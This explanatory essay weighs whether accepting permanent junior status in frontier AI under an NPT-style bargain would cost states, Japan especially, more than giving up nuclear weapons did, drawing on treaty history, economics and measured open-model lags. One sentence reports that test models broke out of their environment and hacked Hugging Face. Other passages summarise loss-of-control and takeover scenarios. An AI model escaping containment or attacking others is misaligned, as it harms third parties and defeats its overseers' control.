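# Why permanent junior status in general-purpose AI may cost more than forgoing nuclear weapons

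## The nuclear nonproliferation bargain and its proposed AI versions

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and binds nearly every other country not to acquire nuclear weapons. Researchers have since proposed similar agreements for general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of work across the economy, the armed forces and government. Under several of these proposals, a few states would continue to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), and the others would rely on them for access. Junior status means staying in that dependent position permanently. Most states that gave up nuclear weapons stayed safe, and many grew rich. It is disputed whether states that accepted junior status in AI would fare as well.

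Japan is an example of both. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states, including Japan, that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, describes the study in the magazine Asterisk. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Germany and Japan never did. Japan joined the NPT and stayed under American military protection. Its factories, hospitals and banks did not need nuclear weapons, and it became one of the richest countries in the world.

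They do have a use for frontier AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July.

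The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it touched on an existing concern in Tokyo about dependence on foreign AI. Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at the Daiichi Life Research Institute, notes in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models* that Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI at the centre of cyber defence. The Japanese government has been setting up AI dialogues with India, France and others to rely less on the top American and Chinese firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). During the ban, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released Fugu, which coordinates several models. Sakana trained no frontier model to make it, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*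 (Stenlund, 2026) reports that in November the company turned to a foundation model of its own, partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology in defence and cyber security.

By forgoing nuclear weapons, Japan gave up only one kind of weapon, and it could rely on an ally's instead. If Japan stayed behind in AI permanently, it would be buying from that same ally a technology its companies and ministries use every working day.

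### What the treaty asks and gives

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Testing a device later does not qualify a state, so India, which tested one in 1974, could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear state. Changing the definition would take an amendment that all five nuclear-weapon states must approve.

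Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage non-nuclear states to make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive, build or otherwise acquire them. Both articles cover explosive devices, not the underlying technology. A non-nuclear state can therefore enrich uranium and reprocess reactor fuel for civilian purposes without breaking its promise, even, as Robichaud puts it, "while coming a screw's turn from assembling a weapon". A state that has no nuclear weapons but could build one fairly quickly is usually said to have nuclear latency, and some two dozen countries retain a degree of it as a hedge.

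Article III requires each non-nuclear state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that places all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards, the agency's checks. The five nuclear-weapon states do not need such an agreement. Every party also agrees not to export nuclear material, or the equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under safeguards. Early inspections were weak because governments declared which sites the inspectors would see, and Iraq ran a covert weapons programme under this system. The IAEA responded with stricter rules in the Additional Protocol, which binds only the states that accept it.

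In return, Article IV gives the non-nuclear states an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a claim to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so in Article V the nuclear-weapon states promised to share the benefits of such blasts without discrimination, at a price that excluded research and development. They would have kept the devices and sold only the service. No such service was ever set up, but some researchers now propose a similar arrangement for AI.

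Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline. By Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, about twenty years after the treaty entered into force.

Article X lets any party leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it needs nobody's permission. The same article gave the treaty a first term of twenty-five years, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states' inferior position therefore has no end date, but a state with reactors and engineers can be legally free of it three months after giving notice.

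### Security guarantees

The treaty's eleven articles don't oblige anyone to defend a country that gives up the bomb; that promise came from alliances. A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, and the American "nuclear umbrella" extends the promise to nuclear retaliation on an ally's behalf. After India's test in 1974, the United States renewed its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions inside the Warsaw Pact. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional because states received protection in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) likewise argues that the regime worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and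 threatening those that did not.

Guarantees cannot explain every case. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty making their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and few of them had a bomb programme to give up. Robichaud suspects that a shared norm against acquiring the weapons mattered more than the guarantees, and adds that nuclear weapons have little value as military assets or political tools for the vast majority of the treaty's members. This ought to temper any comparison with AI, since many countries found it easy to forgo weapons they hardly wanted.

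A nuclear-armed state can also make a weaker promise, called a negative security assurance, not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. When the treaty's members met in 2026, they still disagreed about whether these assurances should be legally binding.

### The treaty in 2026

The NPT remains in force with 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties hold a review conference about every five years. The latest closed in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

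One sentence was a major reason the 2026 NPT Review Conference failed. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities was no longer in the draft. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

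Iran was only part of the trouble. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talk of disarmament, and the drafting history supports this. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments, despite disagreeing on much else. By the fourth revision, the text omitted the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons, and its wording on binding negative assurances was weaker. The first change is relevant to a government considering a junior place in a future AI agreement, because the non-nuclear states had made their own promise permanent in 1995, and by 2026 the draft no longer described the five's privilege as temporary.

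Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, stressed that the treaty's legal obligations stand despite the failure, and told the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to expect others to keep their side while neglecting Article VI. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, sees strong support for the treaty in speeches but weak follow-through. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired. The next review conference is due in 2031.

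### Who holds frontier AI, and what the others can have

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort technologies by depth and breadth. Nuclear weapons were deep but narrow because they transformed warfare and little else, while early information technology was broad but shallow. Frontier AI, in their judgement, is likely to be both deep and broad, which is why a treaty about AI would affect much more of a country's life than the NPT did.

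In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but these trail the American models by some months. The supply of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models, is slightly less concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that matter. Japan therefore buys the models and supplies some of the inputs to them. The June order also showed that a company controls its own models only as long as its government permits.

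Countries outside this small circle can be junior to very different degrees. In a state with full access, firms and ministries use other countries' best models on the same terms as those countries' own customers. Anthropic's foreign customers had roughly this access before the June order and regained it afterwards, but they had no say in the interruption.

Restricted access means that the supplier withholds its newest models, delays them, or limits who may use them and for what. During the weeks of the June order, a Japanese firm lost Anthropic's two most important models but kept the others, which the order did not cover. Even close allies have to watch for such restrictions. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its early access to American models for safety testing, after reports that the White House had restricted it (Japan Today, *UK retains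 early access to test latest US AI models*).

A state with no access can use neither foreign frontier models nor the chips needed to train competing ones, so it has to rely on open-weight models and what it can build itself. The export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 put China partly in this position by limiting its ability to buy or build advanced data-centre chips. China still had the industry to produce strong models, which few other states have. Kashiwamura wants Japan to prepare for the risk of losing access by using open-source models now, while it still has a choice. The supplier sets a junior state's degree of access and can change it within hours.

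### The AI bargains on offer

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their subjects are the early governance of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology and AI is not. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts and lessons from failed schemes, and makes ambitious ones possible to discuss. That is a fair defence of the comparison as an aid to thought, but it leaves open whether the NPT's terms would suit AI. The review's four subjects do not include what states would lose by remaining junior, which comes up mainly in the complaint that a club of advanced states would stratify the world.

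One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, bears on who would sign. They contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have reached no comparable understanding about AI.

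The mildest of the proposed bargains trades chips for safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. Belfield models this on Article III of the NPT but makes it stricter, requiring the importing state as a whole to pass rather than attaching safeguards only to the exported material. The plan would begin with a registry of individual chips, then add audits of who holds them and security features on the chips. It would cover roughly one chip in 400,000. A country denied exports could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. A compliant country could still train frontier models. Belfield concedes that the scheme may be seen as unfair, as the NPT is, and expects the agency to consist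 of American allies without China, at least at first.

Other proposals offer access in return for restraint. Under the regime that Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", a few great powers would keep frontier AI to themselves, agree on norms for its use, and compensate other countries with economic benefits. Those countries might use the models through structured access, sending requests to systems that remain under their owners' control. China would presumably be one of the great powers, while Japan might well be excluded. The great powers have reason to favor such a regime because it reinforces their position and spares them intrusive inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that whether it would be acceptable to the other countries depends on whether they can benefit from the technology without possessing it or the inputs that carry the major risks. If they cannot, the economic cost of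 exclusion would be severe. The excluded states may also want security guarantees as well as economic transfers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think a stratified international system is probably unavoidable.

The remaining kind of bargain is a halt, or a cap on capability, that binds every state, including the leading ones. Campaigners have drafted such a treaty against superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A common limit would spare weaker states the insult of a rule written only for them. It would also demand much more of the leading states, which would have to open their own laboratories and data centres to scrutiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

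## The case that lasting AI inferiority costs more than giving up nuclear weapons

Japan has lived comfortably without nuclear weapons for decades. A bargain like NPT+ could ask it to live without frontier AI of its own as well, and several analysts have given reasons to think this would cost far more. The most persistent of them is Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. These analysts disagree about remedies, but the strongest version of their case runs as follows:

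1. Nuclear weapons serve one purpose, which is to deter or fight a major war. General-purpose AI serves nearly every purpose a modern state has.
2. An ally can make up for a missing bomb by promising to retaliate. No ally can easily make up for missing growth.
3. Where firms or armed forces compete directly, the better AI tends to win, so an older model is a poor substitute for the newest.
4. A lead in AI helps its holder to increase the lead.
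5. A state that falls far enough behind cannot return to the frontier at a price it could pay.
6. Nothing reliably stops the states that control frontier AI from using other countries' dependence against them.

Unlike states that gave up nuclear weapons, a state that permanently accepts junior status in AI will lose economic weight, military strength and political independence together, and each loss will make the others harder to reverse.

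An ally can provide nuclear protection more easily than economic growth. The threat of retaliation deters an attacker regardless of whose missiles would be used, and one American arsenal can protect many allies at once. Growth has to come from a country's own firms, year after year, and sharing AI with those firms is expensive for the ally. As Leicht explains in *Cut Off*, a software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, whereas every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips that could have served somebody else.

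An older, cheaper model isn't enough where one side's AI works directly against another's. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives cyber defence, financial trading and large-scale services as examples. A bank's defences have to hold against whatever its attackers are using now.

The claim that leads in AI grow rests on a feedback loop. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) describe how computing power produces better models, which attract users and revenue, and the revenue buys more computing power. By their count, the United States and China already control 90 percent of the world's computing power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also allows that a small early lead could become much larger.

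In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that a joint project by several middle powers to return to the AI frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion.

### How the chain could run for Japan

Suppose Japan signs such a bargain, and American firms then get each new model six months before Japanese firms do. Leicht concedes that a short lag may hardly matter in industrial research while a new product takes 24 months to come off the production line. The lag matters more once factories are largely automated. An American robot maker can then try a design, feed the results back into its model, patent what works and begin the next round while its Japanese rival is still waiting for the model.

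Japan's exports would then buy less. Leicht expects Japanese machines to earn a shrinking share of a growing world economy, even if Japan keeps getting richer. Most of the tax on the AI companies' profits would go to the US government. The Japanese government might try to protect domestic firms from foreign AI, but firms that use weaker AI make more expensive products and would soon need protection too. Foreign investors might also buy up the robotics companies that give Japan its bargaining power before their owners know what the companies will be worth.

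A country whose share of world output shrinks can afford a smaller share of the world's weapons. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that great powers could outmatch older forces, as could small states or armed groups with advanced AI tools. Japan would still have the American nuclear umbrella, but a threat of nuclear retaliation for an intrusion into a power grid would not be credible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also raises the possibility that AI breakthroughs will undermine nuclear deterrence itself. Either way, Japan would need more military help from the United States, which already supplies its AI.

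By this point the United States could cut Japan off and do it far more harm than Japan could do in return. The dispute need not be about AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht recount that in December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food safety standards. Britain's nuclear weapons did not help it in that dispute.

Political dependence, in turn, makes the economic gap harder to close. Japan's own project, Noetra, is developing models for robotics and other physical machinery. But according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Brookings also discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that Japan has joined. The draft rules out simultaneous membership of "duplicative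 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Still, a government that relied on American troops, models and chips would find such a demand hard to refuse. It would be slower to build an alternative, and its firms would fall further behind.

This whole argument is a projection. In February 2026 Winter-Levy and Leicht judged that a cut-off would do limited damage at that time, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI. Japan also makes materials and equipment that the American chip supply needs. If it keeps that position, Washington's leverage might not become one-sided, as the argument requires.

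### When dependence becomes subordination

When Tom Reed interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he objected that the United States already outmatches most countries in most domains, and they are doing more or less fine. Leicht accepted much of this. He thought Europeans would probably get better and cheaper products from American firms, and he did not think the economic effects alone would be catastrophic. He worries about what happens once the gap in leverage becomes very large. The dominant country might want a natural resource, a military base or more land. The weaker country would still have its parliament and its seat at the United Nations, but it could do little to refuse. At that point, he said, it is difficult to see European countries as "sovereign nations in a relevant sense".

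The argument is about relative power, so rising incomes in junior states would not refute it. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that even if the United States produced 99 percent of world GDP, people elsewhere could still be very rich.

Leicht states three assumptions at the start of *Beware the Permanent Periphery*: AI progress will continue, American developers will take most of the gains, and power will go to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. In *The Moonshot* he reduces the argument to two assumptions: the best systems give their owners a decisive advantage, and no ally can rely on the United States to share them. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier system, however much it costs. Leicht counts himself among the critics who accept this logic but dispute the assumptions. He would rather see allies move closer to American AI, for example by offering sites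 and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access. The suspension of access in June 2026 made him less sure that this would work.

Brookings is concerned with a less extreme condition that could arrive sooner. It considers some dependence on American or Chinese AI unavoidable and often useful, but says dependence becomes subordination when a country has no other supplier, cannot move its systems elsewhere and has too little to bargain with. Such a country may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control over the systems that run its defence, health care and industry. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", which means building independent capacity in some layers of the technology and accepting dependence in the rest.

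The United Arab Emirates' experience suggests that a country can rely on another's AI without becoming its vassal. Chatham House describes how the UAE gave up the aim of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. It became a valued partner, but it had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and few countries have as much to offer.

Leicht thinks a middle power is most likely to ruin itself by closing its market to American AI, while Brookings worries more about a country that lets American and Chinese systems in and keeps nothing of its own. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey treat these two dangers as a single dilemma for Sweden. If Sweden adopts foreign frontier AI, it becomes dependent on the states that control those systems. Those states can restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, and they decide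 what values the systems embed. If Sweden limits its use of AI to stay independent, it risks falling irreversibly behind and, in the extreme case, losing whole economic sectors and its military credibility.

Sweden faced no such choice when it gave up the bomb. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also point to a risk that access would not remove. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A country that only buys AI is exposed to such accidents and has no say in how developers train and test their models. To escape the dilemma, they propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together.

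### The Vassal's Wager

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) presents an extreme version of the argument. Its model has one driving variable, which is how good each country's strongest AI is at AI research. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in that research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI the fastest, so its lead can only grow. In time it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overwhelm every rival.

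In the model, the superpowers respond by racing to superintelligence unless an international agreement prevents it. The race can end in three ways. One superpower may win and dominate the world permanently. The developers may lose control of their AI, in which case humanity dies out or loses power for good. Or a superpower that sees it is about to lose may attack the leader's programme and start a major war. An attack is more likely if AI progress is predictable or if the leader cannot hide how far it has got.

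Middle powers have little influence on which of these happens. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow the race by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but the superpowers could probably replace what was withheld within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because it would mean all-out war over a research threshold that nobody can define precisely.

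States with junior status in AI may fall back on allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the patron must reach overwhelming AI first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rivals. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty, even though nothing could compel it to. Even if each of these four conditions looks likely, the odds of meeting them all are poor. As an illustration, if each had an 80 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the wager would succeed about 41 percent of the time.

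Japan's protection under the nuclear umbrella also depends on an American promise, but if that promise failed, Japan could still leave the NPT and build a weapon. The ally of a superpower with superintelligence would have no similar fallback. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the change as "from anarchy to hierarchy". International relations scholars call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above states, and a state with a decisive advantage in AI could become that authority.

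The model is fragile because nearly all of its conclusions follow from a single variable. If AI progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, the outcome depends on many other factors and is much harder to predict. Even then, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

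### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion depends on AI mattering in many areas beyond the military. If AI mattered only to armies, an ally could make up for a junior state's weakness, much as the United States protects Japan, which has no nuclear weapons. The conclusion also depends on the newest models being worth much more than older ones. Otherwise, a junior state could run an open-weight model on its own computers and rely little on anyone else.

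Part of the case holds even if the lead never widens. If the gap stayed at six months for ever, Japanese banks would still be defending themselves against better AI, and a supplier could still threaten to withdraw access. The Vassal's Wager does need the gap to widen, since otherwise no patron would become all-powerful. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, applies similar reasoning to China. It argues that the size of the gap matters rather than the date of arrival, so China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

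The comparison with nuclear weapons depends heavily on the claim that a state that accepts junior status in AI cannot later return to the frontier. Many countries that gave up the bomb kept some ability to build one later. If a junior state could rebuild a frontier AI programme within a few years, inferiority might still be harmful, but the state could end it when the harm became too great, and its supplier would know that.

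Finally, the argument applies even to a friendly supplier, as long as it is free to change its mind. If a supplier could bind itself to share its best AI on equal terms, that access would replace much of the missing growth, and most of the case would fail. Forethought has looked for ways to bind the United States. American allies could demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, or insist on a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them. Forethought concedes that such a superintelligence would bind the United States only if Americans permanently handed military and political power to an AI, which they might well consider insane, and that other governments would find it very hard to verify that they had done so.

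## The case that access and imitation keep the cost low

Bell Laboratories built the first transistor in 1947. Within ten years a small Tokyo company, later renamed Sony, had licensed the technology and was selling transistor radios. Japan could grow rich from electronics without leading the field, and several scholars expect something similar of AI. They accept that a junior state would lose something by staying behind the leaders, but expect the loss to be modest.

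A country with permanent junior status in AI may lose little, for four reasons. Inventors of general-purpose technologies often keep little of the value they create. AI needs factories, workers and know-how, most of which are outside the leading country. Competition between suppliers lowers prices, and followers copy the leader.

### Who keeps the gains

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices. His figure is an average across the economy, and a company with few rivals could keep much more.

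Forethought applies the same reasoning across borders. A Japanese carmaker that redesigns its assembly line with an American model pays a fee for the model and keeps what the new line earns. The carmaker also supplies things the model lacks, such as a plant, experienced staff, suppliers and a trusted brand. Most such assets are outside the United States, so much of the gain from AI should arise there too. Brookings likewise sees physical and industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers.

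Forethought presents this as the optimistic reading. Owners of factories and know-how can charge for them only while those assets are hard to replace. If AI learned what the carmaker's engineers know, and American robots could build equivalent plants in the United States, the carmaker's share would shrink. Projections of national income differ widely on how far this could go.

Competition should hold down the fee for the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one widely used text comparison and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute found a much larger price gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On hacking tasks that Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every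 time, Opus cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

American companies also compete at the cheap end of the market. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of them, but its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it, depending on the benchmark.

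A buyer who can switch between such suppliers is in a fairly strong position. But *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) finds meaningful concentration among chip and model suppliers. Competition also can't hold prices below the cost of the chips for long, and Leicht expects chips to be scarce.

### Ding's diffusion theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most detailed historical argument for this case. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the larger gains from a general-purpose technology come late, when ordinary firms in many industries learn to use it. This process, diffusion, takes decades because each industry has to rework its own machines and methods. Ding disputes the familiar account in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits before others catch up. In his view, the country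 that benefits most is the one that can train many competent engineers and connect them with industry, even if it doesn't have the best laboratories.

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. British workshops led the world in machine tools around 1800, when Henry Maudslay was building lathes that cut accurate screws. American armouries then developed machinery for making interchangeable gun parts. British officials toured American factories in the 1850s and bought machines for their own armoury at Enfield, so Britain had access to the new equipment.

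The machines spread much further in the United States. Toolmakers who had supplied the gun factories went on to supply makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. From 1862 Congress gave the states land to fund colleges that taught engineering, among other subjects. In 1864 the manufacturer William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread, which much of American industry adopted. An engineer trained in one trade could then be useful in another.

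Germany, meanwhile, had stronger science. A British chemist's discovery had started the synthetic dye industry, but German firms came to make more than four-fifths of the world's supply. If early dominance of new industries determined which country overtook Britain in output per head, it should have been Germany, but by 1914 the United States had done so and Germany had not.

The case is good evidence that inventing a technology and profiting from it are different things. It is weaker evidence that a junior state would do well, because the United States was a continental economy that built its own machine tools. An American supplier also could not switch off a milling machine in Enfield after selling it, whereas an AI supplier can cut off access to its models.

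Ding's account of computing is a warning to Japan in particular, because access to the technology, and even leadership in making its parts, did not ensure that Japan used it well. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

So far, the countries that invent the most AI have not always been the ones that use it most. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Microsoft estimate of the share of people in each country who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States ranked 24th. But the estimate only counts users, so a person who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as much as an engineer who uses one to design turbines.

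### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that people and institutions will absorb AI gradually and remain in control of it. They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the slower process by which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want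 evidence before they approve a new use.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country can be months behind in models without falling far behind economically. A hospital that needs five years to rebuild its procedures around AI loses little by starting with a model that is four months old. They also oppose AI nonproliferation because they think it would be hard to enforce and that concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences on the assumption that capable models will spread.

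The evidence on how fast AI is being adopted is mixed. In a late 2025 European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms, cited by CFR, only 7 percent said they used AI significantly and 27 percent did not use it at all. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. Some customers are adopting AI much faster than factory owners adopted electric motors. Unlike electric motors, AI agents might also do part of the reorganising themselves.

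### All or nothing, or more and less

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, challenge the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because having even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat a country. They compare AI instead with aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform, so a state with slightly worse AI would be slightly worse off.

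They also think suppliers would struggle to keep AI from spreading. A nuclear programme needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a cartel of exporters can withhold. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but smugglers have moved chips into China despite export controls, and better algorithms can make up for some missing hardware. The controls also give Chinese firms a strong incentive to make their own chips. In Horowitz and Kahn's view, export controls give the leader more time but don't stop others from getting the technology.

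Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that a breakthrough in superintelligence could be an exception to the argument, giving its creator a lasting advantage and making AI's value binary. They regard superintelligence as ambiguous and unproven, whereas the Vassal's Wager depends on it.

The contrast with nuclear weapons also raises a problem for the argument that lagging in AI does little harm. A nuclear state can tolerate falling behind because an old bomb can still deter a country that has newer ones, but an old AI model offers no such assurance against a better one. Because AI's value is continuous, a small lag matters little when a company uses AI to keep its accounts, but the same may not be true when two systems work against each other.

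### How followers keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of two ways a follower can copy a leader. The first is to reconstruct the leader's ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

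The second way, usually called distillation, is to train a model on a stronger model's answers. Engineers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about four billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Copying probably can't make up for a large shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows such a gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Much smaller copies also lose ability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

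The leader can also keep its best model private, so followers cannot distil it. It may use that model to speed up its own research, and the lag could then begin to grow.

### The measured lag

Countries that do none of this copying themselves still benefit from it through open-weight models. Once a Japanese ministry has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177.

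On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The difference in ability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's list of findings on open-weight models gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. The gap has stayed small for some time, but it isn't steadily shrinking.

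Other tests show longer lags. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, using nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably more accurate. Raschka's figure of 93 days may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag.

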